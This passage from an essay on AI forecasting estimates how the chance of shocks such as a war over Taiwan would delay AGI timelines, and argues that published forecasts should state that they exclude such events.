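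If a shock has a 4% chance of occurring each year and causes a three-year delay, the average delay is about four months for a forecast three years ahead and 16 months for one 15 years ahead. These averages count only the first shock. They also combine a large chance of no delay with a smaller chance of a three-year one, so a near forecast would most likely not change.

The difference grows if a shock in the final two years of each forecast period comes too late to matter because developers already have the chips they need. The chance of a harmful shock then falls from 12% to 4% for the three-year forecast, but only from 46% to 41% for the 15-year one.

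Shocks are less likely to make machine intelligence miss a distant deadline than a near one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance that shocks won't push AGI past 2042, but an 84% chance that they won't push it past 2100. More shocks may happen before 2100, but there is also more time to recover from them. For example, a war that delays AGI from 2060 to 2070 wouldn't affect a forecast of whether it will arrive this century.

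Many published forecasts leave such shocks out. Some of the best-known dates from the surveys by Grace and colleagues and others came from respondents who were told to assume no major disruption. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts do not mention the possibility of a conflict. In the project's *AI 2027* scenario, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has more compute. According to the essay, a model can reasonably exclude wars, but forecasters should say so and estimate how likely the excluded events are.

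The omission matters more for forecasts of later dates. At 4% a year, the chance of a shock before mid-2028, Kokotajlo's early-2026 median forecast for automated coding, is about 6%. The chance of one before 2045, near Erdil's median for AI that can do all remote work, is about 53%. The risk of war is another reason to expect a long tail of late dates, such as Lifland's 90% date of 2085 for automated coding, but it would hardly affect his 10% date of mid-2027.
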